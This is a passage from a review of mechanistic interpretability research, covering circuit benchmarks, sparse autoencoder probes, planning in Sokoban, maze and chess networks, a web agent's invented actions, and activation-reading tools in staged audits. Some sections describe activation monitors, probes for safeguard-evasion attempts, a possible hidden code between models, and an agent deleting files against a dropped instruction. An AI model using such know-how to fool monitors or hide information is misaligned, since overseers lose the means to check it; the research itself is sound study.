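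Patching every connection exactly scored only 0.28 on the planted circuit. The researchers ran this slow method on fewer examples, and testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a competition on MIB did well by combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects.

### Language models that explain circuits

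MIB tests only whether a method can find a circuit. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether agents can explain what each part of a circuit does. Their benchmark has 84 planted circuits from InterpBench, with 163 parts whose roles are known from the original programs. The agent receives a circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each part, it inspects the activations, proposes a role, then writes and runs an experiment to test it. If the experiment refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times.

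| Model | Right role label | Right account of the task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common of the five role labels would score 44%. The agents' written descriptions of the parts were weaker than their labels, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, and most of their problems came in testing those roles. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run.

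An agent can also reach the right answer without testing anything. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same information on 31 of the circuits in Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the prescribed steps. It described the task correctly as often as the structured agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the model.

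A language model could appear to work out what the parts of a famous circuit do when it is only repeating published descriptions from its training data. Khan and colleagues therefore excluded InterpBench's two indirect-object models. They also tested the agents on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers, which other researchers had published after the agents' stated training cutoffs. Claude got eight of the circuit's ten parts right and two partly right. Gemini got seven wrong, often because it mistook a part whose activity matched the answer for a cause of the answer.

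### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Many explanations depend on features from sparse autoencoders. Researchers can test these features by checking whether they help with a task people already care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected that a probe using only a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in its training examples and so work better on new kinds of request. The test set contained unseen attempts to evade safeguards, along with harmless requests that looked harmful.

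Contrary to the expectation, ordinary linear probes, which read the activations directly, separated the new requests almost perfectly, while probes based on a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes using about 20 features did well on requests like those in training but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when they read the autoencoders' reconstructions, so the reconstructions were missing some of the relevant information.

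The features did help the researchers notice that only the harmless training requests contained questions, a flaw that a probe could have exploited. They corrected this and other flaws before the comparison, so the ordinary probes benefited too. The team still made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, citing failures on other tasks as well.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested the wrong claim. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not produce probes that work better on new data, because what people label "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and exclude irrelevant ones. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still suggested that the autoencoders had missed the right concepts. Another commenter proposed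 predicting the model's own behavior, such as whether it would refuse, which is closer to explaining a decision.

Most other evidence on probing agrees with DeepMind's. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changed inputs, and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders. Simple alternatives were also as good as sparse autoencoders at spotting flaws in datasets. In October 2026, *Shaped SAEs* reported that a newer design improved only marginally on earlier ones across the 113 datasets from the 2025 study. In MIB's tests of where a model stores a concept, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the plain dimensions of the activations.

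In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) questioned the usual measures of autoencoder quality. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all from among the most frequent. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring, for example, 0.87 against 0.90 for how well people could interpret the features and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. If real features behave like the artificial ones, a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour would be among the hardest to find.

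The results for steering are better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features by matching them to topics that users had assigned to forum posts. Steering with these features came close to a standard fine-tuning method on a benchmark where sparse autoencoders had earlier done poorly, but asking the model to mention the topic worked better. The approach needs labelled examples, so it loses some of the main appeal of autoencoders, which is that they can find concepts nobody thought to label.

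### What a passed test supports

Passing a faithfulness test supports a claim about a behaviour on a set of inputs. For the indirect-object circuit, the claim is about the model's average preference for the right name, on sentences from a few templates and with one kind of ablation. The circuit may not explain the model's answer to a particular sentence. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the average partly reflects large errors that cancel out.

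To use a tested circuit to explain an agent's decision, an investigator would have to show that the circuit also reproduces the decision on the agent's own history and on close variations of it. To explain the steps that lead to the decision, the investigator would need further evidence, such as the results of swapping intermediate values. In a network with six hidden neurons, even that evidence fitted more than one algorithm.

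## Decisions of small trained agents in mazes, puzzles and chess

Researchers have explained some decisions of trained agents by testing proposed mechanisms on those decisions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes existing work on agents as limited to toy environments or static settings. The best-developed explanations are of networks that play a box-pushing game, solve mazes or play chess.

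### A plan stored square by square

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in search procedure or model of the rules. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 grid, which makes 6,144 across the three layers, and the network runs through the layers three times before each move.

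Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store a plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer, so it had 160 weights.

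The probes did about equally well in all three layers, and letting them read the surrounding squares as well barely helped. They did far better than similar probes that read the board itself, though that is a fairly weak baseline, because one square of the raw board contains little information about the future. But when the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the probes' predictions improved during the wait, as expected if the network was still working on its plan.

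They tested whether the plan affects behaviour by steering it with the probes' directions. They built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, 200 to test the agent's own route and 200 to test a box's. Without steering, the agent chose the short route. To steer it, they added the probe direction for "never" along the short route and the probe direction for the correct first step on the long one. They counted the steering as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

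| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions often had a success rate of about 30%, perhaps because disturbing the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way. The probe directions worked much more often, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the stored plan, though it doesn't show how the network arrives at the plan.

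### How the network extends and compares routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the weights of another Sokoban network with the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one number per square, and many of the channels are maps of future moves. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

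Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold the plan. When they erased what these channels had carried over from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Editing the channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along probe directions. For box movements, channel edits succeeded 86.3% of the time and probe edits 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers concluded that the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

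The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

1. Weights that read the board activate squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, pass this activation from square to square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The kernels pass this back along the route, which erases the last few steps and allows another route to develop.
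4. Where two routes disagree about a square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest remains.

The researchers tested several of these steps. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active. When they made the negative activations positive, the network failed to erase the neighbouring step in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% of cases in the channels for imminent moves. They suggest that negative activation has other functions in the channels for imminent moves.

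The proposed mechanism also implies that the agent usually takes the shortest route only because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares from completion. The agent took the longer one. When they left three squares to fill on the longer route and two on the shorter, it took the shorter one. Someone who had only watched the agent play would probably have concluded that it preferred short routes.

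The network also fails on some large boards because activation fades as the kernels pass it from square to square. If each square passed on 80% of what it received, to use an invented figure, 11% would be left after ten squares. With weights 1.2 times as strong, each square would pass on 96%, and 66% would be left. The real network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, but solved them up to 25 × 25 when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2. Larger factors could make the plan chaotic.

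Because this account comes from the weights, it isn't tied to one input as an attribution graph is. The researchers found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points. But they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changed the plan for no apparent reason.

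Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether and how it plans. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the 11 findings Du and Chung had listed from the study by Bush and colleagues. They were better at reading the network's plan than at changing it, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends. The original study may have been in the underlying language models' training data, but other agent systems using such models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings.

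### A maze network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, three simple distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

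About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels mark where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting one of the 32,768 activations in this layer to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

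This control was only partial. The researchers calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each target square. Averaged over all squares, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per move, so an agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step path without deviating only 2.6% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

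Some results remain puzzling. Subtracting the difference between activations with and without cheese made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The study doesn't trace how the network weighs the cheese against the corner, so it explains more about how to influence the decision than about how the network makes it.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a program that searches through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board. They asked whether the network considers later moves when it chooses the present one, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme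 before writing the line.

Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. They counted moves by both players, so the third move is the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that affected the strong network's choice of move but hardly affected the weak one's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the strong network's run on the original position, one square at a time.

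In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, excluding the square where the first move ends and any square the researchers had changed. The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Removing one of its 4,096 attention weights lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the square where the third move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

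These results show that the network looks ahead in positions chosen to require it, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, with a weak signal for the seventh, and found evidence that the network considers alternative lines. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head mattered most when the opponent replied by capturing the piece that had just moved.

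### When the network drops the right move

Jenner and colleagues had kept only puzzles the network solved, so they couldn't tell whether the network ever looks ahead without that determining its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. On these puzzles, the tests for look-ahead gave much the same pattern as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects.

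In these puzzles the right move was usually part of a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97.0%, its estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the right move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistake to a general preference for safe play in the late layers. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

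On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also produced solutions to about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so it must do more than stop the late layers from discarding a solution. How those layers implement the preference is unknown. But the finding corrects the earlier work in an important way, because someone who knew only about the look-ahead circuit would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

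Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, breaking both the attention and the MLP layers of a newer Leela network into features. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced this to a feature for one of the player's own pawns, which had no part in the checkmate. Ablating the feature raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% the network gave when the pawn was taken off the board.

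The researchers propose that the pawn makes the network overrate its defensive position. The evidence for this is weaker, because intervening on the proposed intermediate steps changed the moves' probabilities by only two to four percentage points. They found a cause of the mistake but have not explained most of how it leads to the move.

### Why games are easier to explain

All these networks keep the layout of the board in their activations, so researchers knew where to look for information about a square. In Leela, the score for a move depends only on the final activations at the squares where it starts and ends. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that future moves might be stored the same way. A language model's activations have no comparable layout for something like a company's refund policy.

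Researchers can also set up any position and run the network again with little computation. Cruz's experiments took two days on one consumer graphics card. Researchers can remove a pawn and leave the rest of the position unchanged, whereas comparable runs are hard to obtain when an agent works on live websites. In a chess puzzle the best move is known, so researchers can tell a mistake from a reasonable choice and measure how far an edit moves the network towards the right answer.

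Some of these advantages carry over to language models if researchers put the models in a grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes training decoders to read an agent's whole planned path from its activations before and after it writes out its reasoning. The decoders predict all the moves at once because a decoder that predicted them one by one could use its earlier guesses to work out later moves, and so do some of the planning itself.

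## A language-model web agent examined with the standard tools

A live website offers researchers few of the advantages of a board game. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, which Mohamed Aghzal and three colleagues published in November 2026, applies the standard tools in this setting to study why a web agent tries to use page elements that don't exist.

### Search boxes that aren't there

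The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights in 28 layers. At each step, the harness supplied the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model wrote a sentence of reasoning and then an action, which it had to copy from the list except for a few details, such as the text to type into a box. Each action identified its target by a selector, a string that points to one element of the page.

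The researchers counted an action as hallucinated if it was not on the list of available actions. Of the 2,071 actions they collected from 300 episodes, 32.6% were hallucinated. In one episode, the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. The model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop" in the page header.

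Many invented actions had labels like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". The researchers converted activations from the middle and late layers directly into word scores. By layers 21 to 27, the scores had settled on these generic labels for invented actions and on words from the page for valid ones. The Chinese word for "search" often scored highest at layer 24, before the English word did. The researchers infer that the model chooses a plausible strategy without fitting it to the page. This describes the error well but doesn't explain why it happens only on some pages.

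### Predicting the error before it happens

The researchers trained linear probes to tell invented actions from valid ones. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would score a random invented action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time. Probes did better at the point where the model starts writing the selector, even in the first layer.

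Circuit studies usually look for a decision at the token where it appears. The researchers conclude that this would be too late here, because the decision is already fixed before the model starts writing. The probe alone doesn't establish that, since it may respond to the kind of page on which errors are common, such as one without a search box. The strong signal in the first layer may come from text the model has just written, because the network has done little computation by that layer.

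Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for saying that a model has planned a word. An internal representation must cause the model to write the word later and must also shape the words that lead up to it. A model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but needn't plan. Qwen3 models met the standard on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where features for "accountant" made "an" more likely than "a". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights did this unreliably, and even the large ones seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets. The web-agent study did not test whether an early "search" representation shapes the sentence of reasoning as well as the action, which this standard would require.

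### Steering, and a change of format

To find out whether the probe's direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the activations:

x̃ = x + αv, where v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖.

Here w holds the probe's weights, σ is how much each activation varied in training, and α is the steering strength. The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. Steering worked best at layer 17, at the start of the selector. The researchers then repeated the test with the same tasks and selectors, but changed the action list from JSON, a format for structured data, to a plain numbered list.

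| Strength α | Invented actions corrected, original format | Valid actions broken, original format | Invented actions corrected, new format | Valid actions broken, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

At a strength of 80, steering corrected nothing and broke 96.9% of valid actions.

If the best setting's rates held for all of the agent's actions, it would reduce the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%. Out of every 1,000 actions, it would correct about 278 of the 326 invented ones and spoil about 47 of the 674 valid ones. But the correction rates are all multiples of 1/41 for the original format and 1/31 for the new one, which suggests that the researchers tested only 41 and 31 invented actions. A corrected action is on the list, but it may not help with the task. The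 study also gives no results for random directions, which changed the route about 30% of the time in Sokoban.

With the new format, the share of errors that steering corrected at the best setting fell by 27 percentage points, and the probes' predictions got substantially worse. The direction therefore partly reflects the error and partly reflects how the list is written. Developers often change prompt formats, so anyone relying on such a probe would have to retest it after each change.

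A sparse autoencoder did worse. The researchers used one with 131,072 features that others had trained on the same model, and looked for features that were more active on invented actions than on valid ones. The top ten mostly promoted words unrelated to the error. The researchers suggest that sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text lack features for things that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal. This is plausible, but they tested only layer 27, the last one, while the best probe and steering results came from layers 17 and 18.

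### Looking for the parts responsible

Earlier work traced hallucination to MLP layers overriding the information that attention heads bring in from the supplied text. The researchers tested this on cases where the agent had produced a valid action, multiplying each MLP layer's output by ten and adding noise to each attention head, one at a time. Most of these changes had little effect. Those that produced an invalid action usually produced a garbled string, whereas the agent's natural errors are well formed, such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

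They then tried more than 40 combinations of heads and MLP layers. In the best one, they tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. This corrected 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. When they also tripled the output of the attention heads in layer 27, the share of valid actions broken rose to 27.6%.

Circuit analysis assumes that a fairly small set of parts accounts for a behaviour, and the researchers conclude that this assumption fails here. They have good evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from one or two faulty parts that could be turned up or down, but weaker evidence that no circuit exists. Multiplying a layer's output by ten pushes the network far outside its normal range, and scaling a whole layer changes everything that layer does, so this method could not have found the 26 heads for indirect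 objects.

### Looking for the cause in the prompt

The researchers next took cases where the model began a selector's value with "Search" and added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. The probability of "Search" averaged 0.67 after noise on the task description and 0.33 after noise on the action list. The list evidently matters, but it is probably also the longest part, so noise there would disturb the most tokens. Restoring the original activations in the last layer brought back 0.36. This result is not very informative, because those activations already contain the result of nearly all earlier computation. Restoring a single attention or MLP output brought back less than 0.08.

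None of this identifies which feature of the list leads to the error. In the Eiffel Tower example, researchers know which words to swap, but a list of page elements might mislead the model because it is long, lacks a search box or has one confusing label.

The relevant part of the prompt also varies between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector value earlier in the episode, so it could still copy the value from its history when noise made the list unreadable. An experimenter who corrupted only the list would wrongly conclude that the list played no part in those choices.

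Activation patching works best with two runs that differ in one respect, but the agent's valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to make matched pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list of valid actions and running the model again. It invented an action in only 38% of cases and otherwise chose another valid one. At the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached shared about half of their words.

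This drift rules out comparing later steps but doesn't affect the first. In the 38% of cases that worked, the two prompts differed by a single list entry, and patching between them looks feasible. Wang and colleagues also chose their sentences to suit the method. The result would apply only to errors of that kind, which may differ from the ones the agent makes on its own.

### Tool calls that depend on one word

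A month earlier, in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) had studied how a model decides whether to call a tool or answer in text. Researchers can isolate this decision in Qwen3-8B because every tool call begins with the same special token, which makes the choice visible in the first token of the output.

The study used 500 pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. The model calls a tool when asked to "write" a function and answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. Patching the activation at layer 24 and the last prompt token from a "write" run into a "discuss" run made the model call the tool every time. Averaging the difference in activations between the two kinds of run gave a single direction. Adding it produced tool calls on all the held-out "discuss" prompts, and subtracting it prevented them on all the "write" prompts.

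Gong and colleagues also found that the standing part of the prompt, which describes the tools and the format for using them, already inclines the model to call one. With a neutral request, the probability of a call averaged 0.85, but with verbs like "discuss" it fell to 0.004. Using transcoder features, they found that these verbs mainly suppress the inclination, whereas verbs like "write" mostly leave it unchanged. When they switched off the five most important suppressing features, out of about 655,000, the model called the tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts.

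The direction also had an effect in realistic trajectories, with up to 43 tools and between about 5,400 and 15,700 tokens of context. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it caused calls in 70.0% of turns where the model would have answered in text. A random direction of the same size changed the outcome in at most 1.5% of cases. These methods can therefore still work when the history is long, though control was much less reliable than on the matched prompts.

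The web agent's problem is harder because the agent has to choose among many actions, and because nobody has found a single word that changes a valid choice into an invented one. Gong and colleagues did not study which tool the model picks or whether the call is correct. They also found that reproducing the decision accurately takes computation spread over many parts of the network, which agrees with the web-agent study. Their direction works in long trajectories, but they have not shown that the same suppressing features produce the decision there.

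*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's activations just before each action and flags when the agent is about to skip a tool call it needs or make one it doesn't. An ordinary probe on the residual stream predicted these errors well, as it did for invented page elements.

The negative results for the web agent come from one model with 7 billion weights and one kind of error. The researchers built no attribution graphs, so they did not trace which features led to an invented action. They argue that agents that write code, call tools or move through physical spaces pose the same difficulties, but they rely on others' descriptions of those agents' failures. Much more capable models also invent page elements when they have only a few types of action to choose from, but it is unknown whether they do so for the same reasons.

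### Directions that change over a conversation

An agent's context changes much more over a long trajectory than it does when a list is reformatted. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how stable a probe's direction is as the context grows. They trained a classifier on Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. In some examples the user had asked for opposite answers, so that the classifier would not learn only which answer the model was expected to give.

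They then replayed conversations in which the model had supposedly claimed to be conscious or praised the spiritual power of chakras. The classifier still separated true from false on general science questions, but on questions related to the conversation, it began to score false answers as true and true ones as false. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell, from 77.8% to zero.

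When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped depending on which side was being argued. Science fiction stories, which the model could recognise as fiction, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the direction follows the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it believes. Steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation.

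The tests covered only a few conversations, none involving an agent using tools, and did not establish what causes the change. But someone who trains a probe on the first steps of an agent's trajectories can't assume that it measures the same thing at step 200.

### Causes outside the network

Circuit analysis also treats the network as a closed system. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier version of the web-agent study, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues point out that the same computation can succeed or fail depending on the state of the environment. If a website removes a button after the harness has read the page, a sensible click will fail. They also distinguish errors in a single output, such as a malformed command, from errors that build up over a trajectory. Several steps may go smoothly after a bad decision before anything visibly goes wrong, so an investigator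 who examines only the step that failed will miss the decision that caused the failure.

Much of what determines an agent's action is ordinary text and code outside the network. Suppose a user tells an agent early on not to delete files, the harness later drops that sentence when it shortens the history, and the agent then deletes a file. An attribution graph for that command might be entirely accurate and still omit the instruction, because the instruction was no longer in the prompt. Comparing the shortened history with the full one would reveal the cause without access to activations.

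Memory raises the same problem across sessions. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use separate model calls to extract facts from a conversation, decide whether to add, update or delete stored facts, and answer questions from them. In one example, a small Qwen3 model replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking. If the user later asks about the car, the final call may work correctly but give a wrong answer because the fact is no longer stored.

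Mao and colleagues traced transcoder circuits for each kind of call in models of several sizes. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, ablating ten important features clearly disrupted the decision about what to do with a stored fact. They found a comparable effect on extracting facts or answering from them only once the model had 4 billion weights. This fits the car example, in which a model too small to handle the content reliably was already deciding what to overwrite. Like the original attribution graphs, these circuits hold attention fixed, so the method may leave out the part of the computation where the missing effects lie.

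They also used the features to identify which kind of call had caused a wrong answer, and were right 76.2% of the time. A language model that read only the record of the calls was right 73.1% of the time, so using the features improved accuracy by about three percentage points.

Other agents can also influence an agent's decisions from outside, since one agent's message becomes part of another's prompt. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) see this as an advantage for research, because agents communicate in ordinary language and experimenters can read and edit their memory files, notes and tool outputs, then replay events to see what changes. They also suggest asking the agents themselves, but the agents' answers are less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59.

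### Following a failure back along a trajectory

Aghzal and other researchers have proposed explaining agents at several levels by combining tests of behaviour with analysis of the network. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* examines the network. Qian, Wang and colleagues study the behavioural levels in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026). Their method first identifies the steps in a trajectory that led to an action, then the sentences within those steps that did so. It applies to any action, not only to failures, and can detect bias from an agent's memory.

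For the web agent, a combined investigation might go like this:

1. Run the model many times from the start of each step in a saved trajectory. Suppose the error follows in 12% of runs from step 3 and 70% of runs from step 4 (invented numbers). Something that happened during step 3 made it much more likely.
2. Edit the text that step 3 added to the prompt, one piece at a time, until the error becomes rare again.
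3. Find out where that piece of text came from. If an earlier model call wrote it, as a summary or a memory entry, repeat the process for that call.
4. Compare the network's activations on the prompt with and without the piece, using patching or an attribution graph.

The second step would supply a pair of prompts that differ in one known respect and lead to different actions, which the web-agent researchers lacked. It could still miss a cause that has a backup. For example, if the agent can find a selector in both the action list and its own history, removing just one may not change the action. The first step needs a saved copy of the environment, which a live website doesn't provide.

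Researchers also have no good way yet to check the resulting explanations. No benchmark of agent failures with known causes exists, and the web-agent study calls for one. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a test that works when the true cause is unknown, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. If a model makes a coding error because of misleading parameter names, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. In Anthropic's experiments, tools that read activations gave no advantage over reading the transcript, so it is unclear how often the fourth step would add anything to the first three.

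## Reading and changing internal states in staged tests of frontier models

A circuit describes how a network gets from one state to the next. Several newer tools only read or change a state, which makes them practical on models too large to trace in full. Anthropic has used them to audit new models before release, largely in staged scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior.

### Turning an activation into text

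The most detailed readings come from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone. If the prediction is close to the original, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

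The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a final linear step turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − R(z)‖². The researchers report success as

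variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. With invented averages of 0.2 for the top of the fraction and 0.8 for the bottom, the score is 0.75.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off partway and summarises what a model would need to have in mind to continue them. The researchers train the verbalizer to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4.
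2. The verbalizer writes new descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards it more the closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time. The score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The second stage does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore start from summaries and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial behaviour.

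### What the descriptions get right and wrong

A verbalizer and a reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. On five tests where the researchers knew roughly what an activation should contain, the descriptions also became more informative during training, though one score rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests don't show that the descriptions reveal anything a transcript doesn't.

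The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether this changed the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line of verse about a carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used, and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is weaker evidence of a plan than it appears, because the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

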